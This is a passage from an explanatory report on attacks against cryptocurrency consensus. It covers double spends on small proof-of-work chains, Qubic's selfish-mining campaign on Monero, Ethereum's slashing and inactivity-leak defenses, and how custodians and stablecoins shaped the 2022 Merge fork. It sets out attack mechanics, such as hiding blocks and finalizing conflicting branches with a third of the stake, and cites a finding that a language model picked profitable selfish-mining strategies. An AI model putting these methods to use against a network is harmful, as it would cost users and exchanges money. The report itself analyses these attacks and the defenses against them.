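| Bitcoin Gold | 23 January 2020 | 16 | 3 hours | $72,000 |
| Ethereum Classic | 1 August 2020 | 3,700 | 13 hours | $5.6 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 6 August 2020 | 4,200 | 15 hours | $1.7 million |
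| Ethereum Classic | 29 August 2020 | 7,000 | 1 day | Unknown |

The 2018 theft from Bitcoin Gold equaled about three-quarters of the network's average daily transactions in the week before. An attacker may also benefit from chance. Ved reports in *Monero's Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security* that one of the August 2020 attacks on Ethereum Classic came after a major mining pool had gone offline, which left less honest computing power to overcome.

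These cases don't support the idea that an attack destroys a coin's value. Ethereum Classic's coins were worth $860 million in total just before the first August attack and $760 million just before the last, a fall of 12% after two successful attacks. Even if the attacks caused the whole fall and it was permanent, specialized machines would have lost less than a third of their value in Budish's model.

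### Waiting, checkpoints and counterattacks

Recipients can protect themselves by waiting longer before they treat a payment as settled. A longer wait can't make a majority attack fail, but it makes the attacker pay for more mining. If the attacker's payments and the recipients' wait together take a week instead of two hours, the payment Budish's model requires falls from 5% of the attacker's possible gain to 0.09%. However, the attacker also collects a week's worth of block rewards, which may offset much of the added cost. Honest users must also wait a week, which makes the coin much less useful for payments.

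A checkpoint protects older blocks more firmly by preventing nodes from undoing anything before a certain block, however much work a competing branch contains. This defeats an attacker who has been mining in secret for hours, but somebody has to choose the checkpoints, and whoever captures that person or group can decide which history counts.

Budish discusses a design by Leshno, Pass and Shi in which the network stops when it detects two conflicting payments of the same coins, instead of choosing between them. It stays stopped until people agree to restart it. This prevents double-spending, but it also lets anyone able to create such a conflict stop the network.

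Victims can also fight back. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) models a victim, such as an exchange, that gathers enough computing power to extend the original branch. Suppose the original branch has reached block 107 when the attacker publishes a branch that reaches block 108. If the exchange extends the original to block 110 before the attacker's branch gets there, nodes switch back to the original and the deposit reappears.

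*ADESS* (2023), a proposal for deterring double spends, treats the contest between attacker and victim as a war of attrition in which both sides decide after each block whether to pay for another. An attacker who expects the victim to keep going has no reason to start, and Moroz and colleagues show that the game has an equilibrium in which nobody attacks. They also report preliminary evidence of retaliation on Bitcoin Gold.

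Budish accepts the logic but points out that every large participant would have to be ready to carry out a majority attack at any time. Big exchanges might manage this on a small network, where a majority of the mining power is cheap, but a shop that has lost a single payment could not. During the fight, other users' recent payments could also disappear and reappear each time a different chain took the lead.

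### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In 2025, Qubic, a smaller blockchain network, announced that it had taken control of most of the computing power on Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. Monero's mining puzzle is designed for the processors in ordinary computers, so Qubic didn't need to buy special machines. It recruited miners by offering them more than they could earn elsewhere. Qubic sold the Monero coins (XMR) they mined, used the money to buy and destroy its own tokens, and paid the miners bonuses.

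MEXC's *Monero Suffers Deepest-Ever Blockchain Reorganization, Invalidating 118 Transactions* (2025) describes Qubic as "AI-focused", and Qubic's network directs miners' computing power to outside tasks. But Qubic's influence over Monero came from payments to miners, not from any AI system.

Monero was a fairly cheap target. Ved puts its payments to miners at about $120,000 a day, compared with Budish's figure of $36 million for Bitcoin. By Budish's reasoning, matching all of Monero's honest miners for a day would cost roughly $120,000, before subtracting the rewards the attacker would earn.

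On 12 August, Qubic said it had "reached 51% of Monero's hashrate dominance" (hashrate is computing power). The Defiant's *Monero Faces Network Reorg as Community Split over Qubic's Role* reports that Qubic said it had decided not to take over the network for now, because of internal discussions about whether doing so would hurt Monero's price. Ricardo Spagni, a core contributor to Monero, didn't believe the 51% claim. He argued that a miner with a real majority could keep taking the rewards and drive the others out.

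*Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) gives the most detailed measurements. Monero's blocks don't reveal who mined them, so Lee and Kim combined their own records with data that Monero users had collected from Qubic's network. They checked the results against keys that Qubic published after each week, which let anyone identify its rewards. They attributed 13,782 blocks to Qubic, an average share of 23.38%. Its share approached or exceeded 50% in a few short intervals, but it never reached 51% over a full day or week.

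Even those brief peaks don't prove that Qubic had a majority of the computing power at the time. Monero adds about 30 blocks an hour, so a miner with 35% of the power would, by luck, find at least half the blocks in about one hour out of every 15.

An analysis that Qubic's own community paid for also contradicts the claim. In *The Qubic Minority Report*, Deshe, a frequent critic of Qubic, found that Qubic had mined 250 of the 699 blocks, or 36%, in the 24 hours up to noon on 12 August. Deshe concluded that Qubic had at least 28% of the computing power and that a majority was implausible.

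### Did the campaign pay?

Qubic didn't need a majority to disrupt Monero because it used selfish mining, in which a miner hides new blocks and chooses when to publish them. For example, if the public chain ends at block 100, Qubic may have secretly found blocks 101 and 102. When another miner publishes a different block 101, Qubic releases both hidden blocks. Nodes switch to the longer branch, and the other miner loses the reward. If Qubic has only one hidden block, the branches tie and Qubic may lose its reward instead.

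In a tie, other miners almost always built on the competing block. Lee and Kim think this is because Qubic's blocks tended to reach them later. Lee and Kim identified ten periods of sustained selfish mining, during which Qubic had an estimated 28.33% of the computing power. They then compared Qubic's results with what different strategies should have earned.

| Strategy with 28.33% of the computing power | Share of accepted blocks |
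|---|---|
| Publishing every block at once (honest mining) | 28.33% |
| Standard selfish mining, predicted | 24.56% |
| More cautious selfish mining, predicted | 23.71% |
| Qubic's actual result | 25.75% |

Selfish mining also slows the chain, and Monero then makes its puzzle easier. The easier puzzle gained Qubic about 462 blocks between the ten periods. Its total was still only 11,045 accepted blocks, 4.0% fewer than honest mining should have produced.

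Over the whole campaign, nodes discarded about 9% of Qubic's blocks and 4% of everyone else's. Some of this was probably due to mistakes, since in eleven cases Qubic wasted work by mining two competing blocks at the same height.

*When Does Being Selfish Pay Off?* (Finkbeiner, Shaw and Almashaqbeh, 2026) finds that classic selfish mining typically takes tens of weeks to become profitable, while Lee and Kim's data cover about eleven weeks. A more skillful attacker might do better. The paper also finds that paying other miners to cooperate can bring profits up to 15 times sooner, and that an AI language model and a simple decision tree both reliably chose the most profitable strategy at low cost.

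Qubic may have cared more about publicity than mining income. Its token rose by nearly 30% in the week of the announcement, while XMR fell by about 11%. Neither change lasted, and between 1 August and 17 October XMR lost only 1.0% while Qubic's token lost 43.2%. If Qubic hoped to profit by damaging Monero, it gained little from these price changes.

### How Monero and the exchanges responded

Several exchanges stopped handling XMR in August. WhiteBIT paused deposits and withdrawals as a precaution and later resumed withdrawals. Pausing deposits protects an exchange from a double spend, but pausing withdrawals stops customers from moving their coins elsewhere. BitMEX Research, part of another exchange, found no evidence of a double spend in the six-block reorganization in August.

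Monero's users meanwhile tried to expose Qubic's hidden blocks. They connected to Qubic's network, intercepted messages between its computers and sometimes reconstructed a complete block, which they tried to publish before Qubic did. Qubic began encrypting the messages, changed the keys repeatedly and finally left transactions out of the blocks it shared internally, so that nobody could rebuild them in time. Lee and Kim can't tell whether the users reduced Qubic's rewards, but Qubic appeared to rely on fewer and more tightly controlled computers as it tried to keep its blocks secret.

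On 14 September, a hidden branch replaced 18 blocks, the most in Monero's history. ForkLog's *Monero Experiences Largest Block Reorganisation in 12 Years* (2025) attributes the reorganisation to Qubic, while Crypto News Australia's *Monero Jumps 7% Despite 18-Block Reorg and Security Concerns* calls this likely but unconfirmed. The reorganisation invalidated 117 or 118 transactions, depending on the report. Monero's usual wait of 10 blocks was too short to protect all of them, so the Monero Research Lab advised people to wait longer. XMR's price rose more than 7% in the following hours, which again suggests that an attack doesn't necessarily reduce a coin's value.

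Developers also proposed distributing checkpoints through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. Critics objected that this would make Monero less decentralized, but a researcher known as Rucknium thought a temporary version was very likely. Another proposal would have nodes give less weight to blocks that arrive suspiciously late, which works only if honest blocks travel quickly and clocks are reliable. A third would have other pools mine on top of Qubic's hidden branch whenever they could detect it, but many users might resent pools helping to extend the attacker's chain.

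Lee and Kim do not describe a fork to exclude Qubic. Copying the ledger would not have kept its miners out, and changing the mining puzzle would probably have done little, because ordinary processors can run many different ones. Deshe blames Monero's reliance on such processors, since their owners can join an attack and then go back to other work. Specialized machines would give miners more to lose, but would also give their manufacturers more influence.

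## Can a proof-of-stake network expel a majority holder?

Under proof of stake, an attacker's power comes from coins on the ledger, and a fork can leave those coins out, as Hive did. A fork couldn't have shut out Qubic's miners, whose power over Monero didn't come from coins on its ledger. Ethereum, which switched from proof of work to proof of stake in September 2022, has rules that can weaken an attacker without anyone editing a balance. They shrink the deposits of validators who stop voting on a branch, so an attacker who stays off the honest branch gradually loses influence there.

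### What a third, a half and two thirds of the stake allow

Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. An epoch is 32 of these intervals, or 6.4 minutes, and each validator votes for one checkpoint per epoch. Validators with two thirds of the stake justify a checkpoint by voting for it. It normally becomes final once validators justify the next one too, and Ethereum's software won't abandon a final block on its own.

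The network's guide, *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, describes how an attacker's power grows with their share of the stake. The last column gives the value of each share at about $2,070 per ether, the price on 10 November 2026.

| Share of the stake | What the attacker can do | Value of the coins |
|---|---|---|
| Over a third | Stop blocks from becoming final or, with control over the timing of messages, make two conflicting branches final | $30 billion |
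| Over half | Decide which branch grows, censor transactions and replace recent blocks | $45 billion |
| Two thirds | Make any branch final alone and replace blocks that were already final | $60 billion |

These values apply to someone who gains control of coins that are already staked. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) puts the total stake at 43.8 million ether at the end of September, or 35.9% of the supply. An outsider who stakes new coins also increases the total, so they would need another 43.8 million ether to reach half. Reaching two thirds would take 87.6 million, but only about 78 million are unstaked. A group with two thirds of the stake would almost certainly have to include existing stakers, or companies that stake for other people.

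### What slashing can prove

For an attacker to make two conflicting branches final, validators holding at least 67 of every 100 staked coins must vote for each branch, so validators holding at least 34 must vote for both. Every vote is signed, so two contradictory votes from the same validator prove misconduct, and the software can slash that validator's deposit without anyone judging its motives. The penalty grows with the number of validators who misbehave at the same time, and if a third of the stake does so, they lose their entire deposits.

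An attacker with 34% of the stake could try to finalize two conflicting branches by showing each one to a different half of the honest validators. Each branch would then have 34% plus 33% of the stake, just enough to become final. People would still have to agree on which branch to keep, but the attacker would have lost 34% of all staked ether to disrupt the network once.

Censorship leaves no contradictory signatures. An attacker with 60% of the stake can ignore all blocks and votes from the other 40% and build only on its own blocks. *The governance / fairness tradeoff in Casper*, a post about Ethereum's finality rules, points out that the protocol cannot distinguish this from the 40% going offline. People who were online at the time know that the censored validators were sending votes, but they can't prove it to someone who was offline.

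### How a minority can drain the majority's deposits

Buterin described the minority soft fork as a response to censorship in *Responding to 51% attacks in Casper FFG* (2019). The censored validators reject the attacker's chain and build their own branch. This works only if users and exchanges deliberately configure their nodes to follow the new branch, because ordinary software follows the branch with the most votes.

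A penalty called the inactivity leak then starts to help the minority. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical handbook on Ethereum, explains that the leak begins when a branch goes more than four epochs without finalizing a checkpoint. The branch's software burns part of the deposit of every validator who isn't voting on it, and the penalty grows with each epoch of absence. Each branch tracks balances separately, so a validator absent from one branch loses coins only there.

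Suppose honest validators have 40 units of stake and the attacker has 60. The honest branch can finalize once the attacker's deposits there have shrunk to 20, because 40 of 60 is two thirds. *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (2024) analyzes the speed of the leak, and a summary of it, *Inactivity Leak unveiled*, gives the formula. After *t* epochs of absence, a deposit that started at *s*₀ has shrunk to

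*s*(*t*) = *s*₀ · e^(−*t*²/2²⁵).

The attacker's deposits therefore fall to a third of their original size after about 6,070 epochs, or 27 days. The attacker's branch must likewise drain the honest deposits, but only from 40 to 30, which takes about 14 days.

| | Before the split | Honest branch when it finalizes | Attacker's branch when it finalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest validators | 40 | 40 | 30 |
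| Attacker | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Time since the leak began | | 27 days | 14 days |

Ethereum also ejects validators whose balance falls too low, but this hardly speeds up finalization on the honest branch. eth2book calculates that an absent validator with 32 ether reaches the limit, a counted balance of 16 ether, after 4,686 epochs, or nearly 21 days. The honest branch would finalize then if ejection were immediate, but validators have to leave through a queue. Sigma Prime's *Inactivity leak under MaxEB (EIP-7251)* estimates that removing more than a third of them this way would take months. Validators can now hold up to 2,048 ether each, and one that large would have to lose over 99% of its deposit before reaching the limit.

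Buterin expected a majority attack to cause "a day or perhaps a week's disruption". Under the current rules, an attacker with 60% of the stake could keep the honest branch from finalizing for almost four weeks. For about half of that time, the attacker's branch would be the only one with newly finalized blocks, and an exchange that only waited for finality would accept it. Users therefore have to choose the honest branch long before the inactivity leak has shrunk the attacker's stake there enough for that branch to finalize. If they don't, the honest validators lose a quarter of their deposits on the branch people use, while the attacker loses nothing on it.

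### Keeping the attacker off the new branch

The leak only penalizes absent validators, so an attacker could move to the honest branch and outvote everyone there too. Buterin's plan prevents this with another slashing rule. Each vote runs from a justified checkpoint to a newer one, and a validator may not cast a vote that encloses another of its own. Suppose checkpoint 10 was the last one justified before the split. The attacker's chain then justifies checkpoint 11, and the attacker votes from 11 to 12. If the attacker later votes from 10 to 13 on the honest branch, that vote encloses the earlier one, and the attacker's deposit can be slashed.

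The minority can set this trap quickly if the attacker has more than two thirds of the stake, because the attacker's chain will keep justifying new checkpoints. An attacker with 60% can't justify any until the honest deposits on that chain have shrunk from 40% to 30% of the original total stake, so the minority would have to wait two weeks for the trap to work.

People can also expel an attacker directly by changing the software. Ethereum's guide mentions either removing the attacker's validators without further penalty or also burning some or all of their stake. Removal alone would still delay the attacker's return, because new deposits have to wait in a queue. The guide estimates that doubling the total stake takes about 200 days, though it relies on older figures. But someone has to decide which validators belong to the attacker. Buterin, in a passage quoted by Bitcoin Magazine, considers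 it an advantage that the leak requires no explicit "hard fork to delete coins".

The leak doesn't remove the attacker completely. In the example, the attacker still has a third of the stake when the honest branch finalizes. The penalties are designed to continue for a while after that, so that the network doesn't immediately lose finality again. At the rates eth2book gives, an attacker who stayed away would lose about 6 more units over the next nine days, leaving them with about a quarter of the remaining stake, too little to block finality alone.

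Nobody has carried out such a fork on Ethereum under proof of stake. The fork that refunded The DAO's victims took place under proof of work. The January 2026 edition of eth2book mentions only one inactivity leak on the main network, which lasted nine epochs in May 2023. It followed a technical failure rather than an attack, and Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* puts the total penalties at about 28 ether. The weeks-long leak that would break a majority's power exists only in calculations and simulations.

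### How much of the response can software handle?

In July 2024, Buterin called for Ethereum to prepare for majority attacks. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin pushes for Ethereum to respond to 51% attacks* (2024), he wanted validators' software to detect censorship and "automatically counter-censor the majority chain". Honest validators would then all end up on the same minority branch, so users would have one obvious branch to support and wouldn't need to organize a fork during a crisis.

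In October he explained in *Possible futures of the Ethereum protocol, part 1* why this idea can't be fully automated. Full automation would amount to a consensus rule that always survives a dishonest majority, and researchers have proved that such rules can exist only under very restrictive conditions. One difficulty is that nodes receive messages at different times. Suppose nodes reject any chain that has left out a valid transaction for an hour. An attacker could time a transaction so that half of the honest nodes think the hour has passed and the other half don't, which would split the honest nodes.

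Buterin therefore proposed partial automation. Nodes could refuse to treat a chain as final, or refuse to follow it at all, if it omitted transactions they had seen for long enough. The attacker might still cause confusion but wouldn't get "a quick clean victory".

He also suggested raising the share of votes needed for finality from 67% to, say, 80%. Home stakers might then be able to block an attacker, since they would need only 21% of the stake. In the 40-against-60 example, with the leak unchanged, the attacker's branch would take about 25 days to finalize instead of 14, and the honest branch about 34 instead of 27. This would give users more time to organize before the attacker's branch became final. But an attacker could also halt finality with just over a fifth of the stake instead of a third.

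Ethereum's developers have since specified a narrower defense against censorship, called FOCIL. A single specialist now assembles each block and can leave out any transaction. Under FOCIL, a committee of validators publishes lists of waiting transactions, and the block has to include those transactions. *Hegotá*, the Ethereum website's page on the upgrade that will contain FOCIL, lists the second quarter of 2027 as the upgrade's expected date. As of late November 2026, the preceding upgrade, Glamsterdam, had no date for the main network.

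FOCIL should stop a few block builders from censoring people, but a majority of validators could still vote for blocks that ignore its inclusion lists. Buterin warns of this weakness in his October essay, in a related design where small stakers write the lists and large ones vote on blocks. Public lists might at least make the censorship easier to see. The security roadmap in *A more secure Ethereum*, current to mid-2026, includes FOCIL and research on faster finality but no automated recovery from a majority attack.

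### When can a penalty spare honest participants?

Changing a mining puzzle destroys the value of honest miners' machines along with the attacker's. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) examines when a network can avoid this damage. It considers attacks that get honest users to accept two conflicting records as confirmed. A network is defined as "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if every such attack costs the attacker money without reducing the value of honest participants' resources. Whether a network can achieve this depends on how reliably messages travel and whether honest validators stay online.

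| Delivery of messages | Honest validators | Attacker's share | Can the penalty fall on the attacker alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a known time | Sometimes offline | Half or more | No |
| Possibly delayed for an unknown time | Always online | A third or more | No |
| Within a known time | Always online | Less than two thirds | Yes, with a suitable proof-of-stake design |

The first result also covers proof of work. Two groups with equal resources might each confirm transactions without hearing from the other, where one group is honest and the other is hiding its messages. When the hidden messages appear, someone who has just come online can't tell which group was hiding. Any rule that punishes the dishonest group would punish the honest one if their roles were reversed.

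In the second case, two honest groups can't reach each other, but the attacker can reach both. The attacker helps each group confirm a different record, then sells the staked coins and leaves before the groups can compare their records. No penalty works in this case, even one that also hurts honest participants.

In their third, more encouraging result, Budish and colleagues design a protocol that produces proof of guilt whenever two confirmed records conflict. All honest validators receive the proof before the attacker can withdraw, then agree on a new ledger without the guilty deposits. The protocol relies on a known limit on message delays, but that limit can be days or weeks during an attack, and people may communicate outside the network. The attacker's coins must stay locked for at least that long, which helps justify Ethereum's slow withdrawals. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint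 8* (2026) lists a proposal to let validators leave faster. Faster exits would help stakers escape a captured network, but could also help an attacker leave before being penalized.

This protection doesn't work against an attacker with two thirds or more of the stake, and Budish and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol of this kind can do better. It also covers only conflicting records. A holder with 60% of the stake who censors everyone else creates no conflict and no proof of guilt, so the minority must again persuade users to follow a fork.

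### Whose coins would the fork burn?

The largest stakes often represent many people's money. Jones (2026), in *Bitmine’s ETH Treasury Hits 4.9% of Supply Amid Staking Risks*, reports that one company, Bitmine, owns 4.9% of all ether and has staked most of it. About 36% of ether was staked in early November, according to EconoTimes' *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading* (2026), so Bitmine has between about 7% and 13.5% of the stake. It can't stop finality alone, but three holders with 13.5% each could do so together.

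A government could get such holders to act together without buying any coins. In August 2022, the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from. Fortune (2022) describes a claim circulating on social media that 66% of validators, including the exchanges Coinbase and Kraken, would comply with the sanctions. Some users feared that these validators would reject blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he would rather close the company's staking service than censor the network.

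If exchanges with 60% of the stake did censor, a successful minority fork would burn two thirds of their stake, much of it belonging to customers who had no say in the decision. That prospect may discourage an exchange from censoring, as the deterrence argument predicts. But it also gives millions of customers a reason to oppose the fork, and the exchanges help decide which branch trades as ether, so the threat is less believable against a custodian than against an attacker who owns the coins.

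A minority could also abuse this remedy. One reply to Buterin's 2019 post argued that ether holders have a reason to side with the minority whoever is at fault, because the minority's branch burns more coins and so makes the remaining ones more valuable. In the example, the honest branch burns 40 of every 100 staked units, or about 14% of all ether, while the attacker's branch burns only 10. Validators could therefore deliberately go silent, accuse the majority of censorship and profit from the fork. Buterin replied that ether holders and honest validators are largely the same people, so the community wouldn't want to destroy honest deposits. Another reply warned that an attacker could forge evidence and make the dispute look like an ordinary political disagreement.

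Buterin wants to limit what people ask of social consensus. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says Ethereum’s consensus is ‘fragile’ and should not be stretched* reports that in May 2023 he warned against attempts to "recruit" it for an application's own purposes. Blockworks' *Don’t Overuse Social Consensus, Vitalik Warns* describes his example of a payment network built on Ethereum and marketed as safe because its failure would be too damaging for the community to ignore. If a bug let someone steal users' money, Ethereum would supposedly have to fork to rescue them. Buterin argued that the community should resist such expectations. The community had already refused a rescue once, when a bug in software from the company Parity permanently locked up 513,774 ether.

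Sreeram Kannan, a co-founder of EigenLayer, agreed. EigenLayer lets people use staked ether to secure other services. Kannan also rejected "subjective slashing", in which people judge who is guilty without relying on cryptographic proof, because a dishonest majority could use it against honest validators.

Buterin's warning was about rescuing failed applications, and he still relies on social consensus to defeat an attack on Ethereum itself. The two cases may be hard to tell apart. If most validators obeyed a sanctions order, some users would consider that an attack on the network and see a fork that burned those validators' deposits as self-defense. Others would see the fork as confiscation from companies that were following the law.

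## How do custody, liquidity and coordination costs keep people from leaving?

Anyone who wants to leave a captured network faces several obstacles. Companies hold many people's keys, a fork can't duplicate the dollars behind a token, and people have to move at roughly the same time. A minority fork that burned the exchanges' stake would still need exchanges to list its coin.

Ethereum's switch to proof of stake on 15 September 2022, called the Merge, showed how these obstacles work on a large network. Some miners kept the old rules running on a separate network, EthereumPoW, and anyone who held ether at the split received the same number of the new network's coins, ETHW. Although nobody had captured Ethereum and the miners were mainly protecting their income, people's assets had to go through a split as they would if users were escaping a captor.

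### Whoever holds the keys chooses the branch

Suppose that in the small ledger of Ana, Ben and Carla, Ben keeps his 20 coins at an exchange. The ledger lists the exchange as their owner, and only the exchange's private records show that it owes Ben 20 coins. After a fork, the exchange controls 20 coins on each branch. It can credit Ben with the coins on both branches, or credit him with those on one branch and keep or ignore the rest. It also decides which coin trades under the old name. Ana holds her own key, so she can use her coins on both branches without asking anyone.

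Ben can withdraw his coins before the split only if he knows about it and the exchange lets him. *DeFi Lending During The Merge* (Heimbach and Schertenleib, 2023) reports that Binance, the largest exchange, suspended withdrawals around the Merge. It also withheld the ETHW on any ether that customers had borrowed. Some other exchanges announced beforehand that they would credit customers with ETHW. The amount a customer received therefore depended on the exchange's policy as well as the number of coins in the account.

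Exchanges typically promise not to vote with customers' tokens, according to *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023). But an exchange that keeps this promise still has to choose how to treat a fork. Kwokchain argues that people with little time to study a dispute accept whatever their exchange or wallet offers by default, and notes that a coin's total value often rises when a large exchange lists it. Shareholders in Bitmine, the company with 4.9% of all ether, have even less say because their shares give them no coins to move to a fork.

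Custody can therefore limit how much of a network's value leaves. Suppose, for illustration, that custodians hold 40% of a coin and all stay on the captor's branch. If value follows the coins, at most 60% can leave, even if every other holder joins the fork. The captor in the earlier example, who paid 100 million dollars for control, would then profit once the gain from capture passed 150 million. If 90% could leave, the gain would have to pass 900 million. Custodians who side with the fork have the opposite effect, because they bring all their customers at once.

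### The dollars exist only once

Many tokens are claims on something outside the network. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, holds a dollar or an equivalent asset for each token. A fork doubles the number of tokens but not Circle's reserves, so the company can honor only one set. Five weeks before the Ethereum split, when the network held over $45 billion of USDC, Circle announced in *USDC and Ethereum's Upcoming Merge* (2022) that USDC "can only exist as a single valid 'version'" and that it would support only the proof-of-stake branch. Locke's *Stablecoin giants Circle, Tether back Ethereum's 'merge'* (2022) reports that Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, backed the same branch that day.

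Circle could choose differently next time, because its *USDC Terms* let it "in its sole discretion, determine which fork it will support, if any". Circle may also suspend redemptions when a network forks, with little or no warning. Holders without a Circle account can't redeem their tokens at all, so they have to find a buyer.

The choice may not be entirely Circle's either, because under the terms a valid legal order can require the company to freeze tokens or surrender the dollars behind them. A captor who persuades a court that the fork violates its property rights, as Sun's side said of the freeze on Steem, might win the issuer's support that way. Aronoff, Calabia and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* that large issuers can influence how a blockchain is governed and so threaten its neutrality. They also note that some supposedly open blockchains are controlled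 by a few organizations, which commonly pay the largest issuers to offer their stablecoins there. A group fleeing a captor might also have to pay issuers to support its fork.

Stablecoins are the best-known tokens that get their value from some other asset, but Heimbach and Schertenleib write that the vast majority of tokens issued on Ethereum do, and that people expected the copies of these tokens on EthereumPoW to be worthless.

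### One loan on two branches

The damage also spreads to coins that a fork does copy, as in the following loan. Ana deposits 2,000 USDC in a lending program as collateral and borrows 1 ether that Ben has deposited there. Ether trades at $1,500 and ETHW at $45, roughly their prices at the Merge. The network then splits, and Circle supports only one branch.

| | Branch that Circle supports | Branch that Circle rejects |
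|---|---|---|
| The coin Ana borrowed | 1 ether, worth $1,500 | 1 ETHW, worth $45 |
| Her collateral | 2,000 USDC, worth $2,000 | 2,000 copied USDC, worth nothing |
| Her best choice | Repay and recover the collateral | Keep the coin and abandon the collateral |
| What Ben gets | His ether back, with interest | A claim that nobody will pay |

Lending programs normally protect people like Ben by letting an outsider, called a liquidator, repay a doubtful loan and take the collateral at a discount. On the rejected branch, a liquidator would have to give up a coin worth 45 dollars to receive tokens worth nothing. So Ben loses his ETHW, even though ETHW doesn't depend on any outside asset.

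Falk's *The Ethereum Merge and the Prospect of a New Currency* describes why people had a reason to borrow ether against USDC just before the Merge, the reverse of what Aave's users normally did: USDC would be nearly worthless on the branch Circle rejected. Falk also points out that Circle can block all USDC transfers on that branch, which could trap people who had borrowed USDC against ether. They could otherwise repay their debt there with the nearly worthless tokens and recover their ETHW, the branch's version of ether. If Circle blocks transfers, they can't repay, and the ETHW stays locked up.

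Shortly before the Merge, Marc Zeller, who worked with developers at Aave, estimated the resulting hole in a copied Aave at $1.4 billion. "DeFiPoW is dead on arrival," Zeller concluded, according to Blockworks' *Stablecoins Will Only Have Value on PoS Ethereum Post-Merge*. (DeFi is short for decentralized finance, the lending services and exchanges that run as programs on a blockchain.)

### Did stablecoins make Ethereum unforkable?

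Two investors, Qureshi and Lee, had predicted this outcome almost three years earlier in *Ethereum is now unforkable, thanks to DeFi*. They imagine a bitter dispute over a change to Ethereum's mining puzzle, in which the issuer of USDC announces which branch it will support. Lending services and exchanges then have to follow, whatever their users prefer, because the alternative is to remove USDC from all of them before the split. Removing it would force borrowers to close their loans early, and holders would all try to sell at once.

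The other branch then loses its services and developers. The services that report prices to lending programs stop, and anything that relied on them breaks. Maker is a lending service that issues a stablecoin against ether. Its collateral on this branch loses most of its value, so Maker shuts down its copy there. Exchanges refuse to list the copied tokens, and the volunteer developers gradually leave. Qureshi and Lee conclude that Ethereum "will never again have a meaningful minority fork".

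The first part of the prediction came true in 2022, when both large issuers rejected EthereumPoW. Prices and mining also fit the argument fairly well. ETHW traded at about 3% of ether's price at the split, then fell by more than 75%. Forkast reports a price of $8.01 a day later, about 0.5% of ether's.

*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) tracked where the miners went. It expressed each network's computing power as an equivalent amount of the type Ethereum had used, in trillions of calculations per second (TH/s).

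| Network | 7 September 2022 | 15 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 874 TH/s | none |
| Ethereum Classic | 50 TH/s | 308 TH/s |
| EthereumPoW | did not exist | 46 TH/s |
| Ethereum Fair, a second fork | did not exist | 6 TH/s |

EthereumPoW attracted only about 5% of Ethereum's former computing power, although its founders had created it for miners. Ethereum Classic, which had been running since 2016, gained more than five times as much. A single large miner controlled Ethereum Fair from the start. EthereumPoW still had miners in March 2023, but mining on it paid about an eighth of what Ethereum had paid for the same work.

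However, minority forks also started out cheap before stablecoins mattered. According to DSHR's Blog (2022), Ethereum Classic's coin opened at $0.60 in July 2016, when ether cost $12.97. That is 4.6% of ether's price, not much more than ETHW's 3%, and Ethereum had hardly any tokens backed by outside assets then. Much of the discount in 2022 may therefore have arisen, as in 2016, because most people wanted to be on the chain everyone else used. The two coins differed more afterwards. Ethereum Classic's coin later peaked at $137, almost 3% of ether's peak price, while ETHW lost most of its value within a day. Stablecoins could explain this difference, but so could the motives behind the two forks. Ethereum Classic's supporters objected on principle to rewriting balances, whereas EthereumPoW mostly offered miners a way to keep working.

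The 2022 Merge also didn't test whether stablecoin issuers can overrule a majority. Falk calls them "kingmaker" in a fork, but nearly everyone already favored the branch they chose. A harder test would be a fork in which most users want to leave a captor but Circle, for legal reasons, continues to recognize the captor. Qureshi and Lee's reasoning implies that the users would lose, and that if Circle sided with the users instead, the captor would be left with the empty branch. Stablecoins can therefore make a fork fail or succeed, but either way a company outside the network makes much of the decision.

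### Early leavers and late ones

Even people who know which branch they want may be unable to get their coins in time. A lending pool can repay only the coins it hasn't lent out. Suppose lenders have deposited 100 ether and borrowers have taken 70. The first lenders to ask can withdraw the remaining 30, and everyone else has to wait until borrowers repay or new lenders deposit more.

Before the Merge, both sides wanted to hold the same coins. Whoever had ether in their own wallet at the moment of the split would receive the ETHW, even if the ether was borrowed. Heimbach and Schertenleib calculate the highest yearly interest rate at which borrowing still paid off:

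*r* = (1 + *w*)^(1/*T*) − 1.

*w* is the price of ETHW as a share of ether's price, and *T* is the time left until the split, in years. If ETHW is worth 3% of ether, borrowing eight days before the split is profitable at any annual rate below about 285%. One day before, that threshold is over 4.8 million percent. Aave's rate could not rise above 103%, so interest alone could not have discouraged borrowers or fairly compensated lenders for what they were giving up.

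Aave and Compound token holders saw the danger and voted to restrict ether borrowing. One reason, Falk explains, was that Aave pays liquidators from its pool, so if borrowers had taken all the ether, Aave couldn't have liquidated failing loans backed by ether.

| | Compound | Aave |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion began | 16 August | 23 August |
| Change took effect | 10 September | 7 September |
| New rule | At most 100,000 ether on loan, with steeper interest | No new ether loans |
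| Highest share of deposits on loan | Under 35% | 100% |
| Coins traced from large borrowers to exchanges | 49,206 | 251,329 |

Aave ran out of ether even though it had stopped lending, because lenders kept withdrawing. Lenders' average deposit fell sharply before the split, which suggests that large lenders left and small ones stayed. Heimbach and Schertenleib presume that the larger lenders were more sophisticated and left in time.

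The borrowers gained ETHW worth more than $13 million at the time of the Merge, at the lenders' expense, from the coins that Heimbach and Schertenleib traced to exchanges. That figure is a minimum because they followed only direct transfers by borrowers who had added more than 1,000 ether of debt. They can't prove that the borrowers sold, although selling is the most likely reason to send coins to an exchange. On Compound, the wallet with the largest increase in debt belonged to Alameda Research, a trading firm linked to the exchange FTX.

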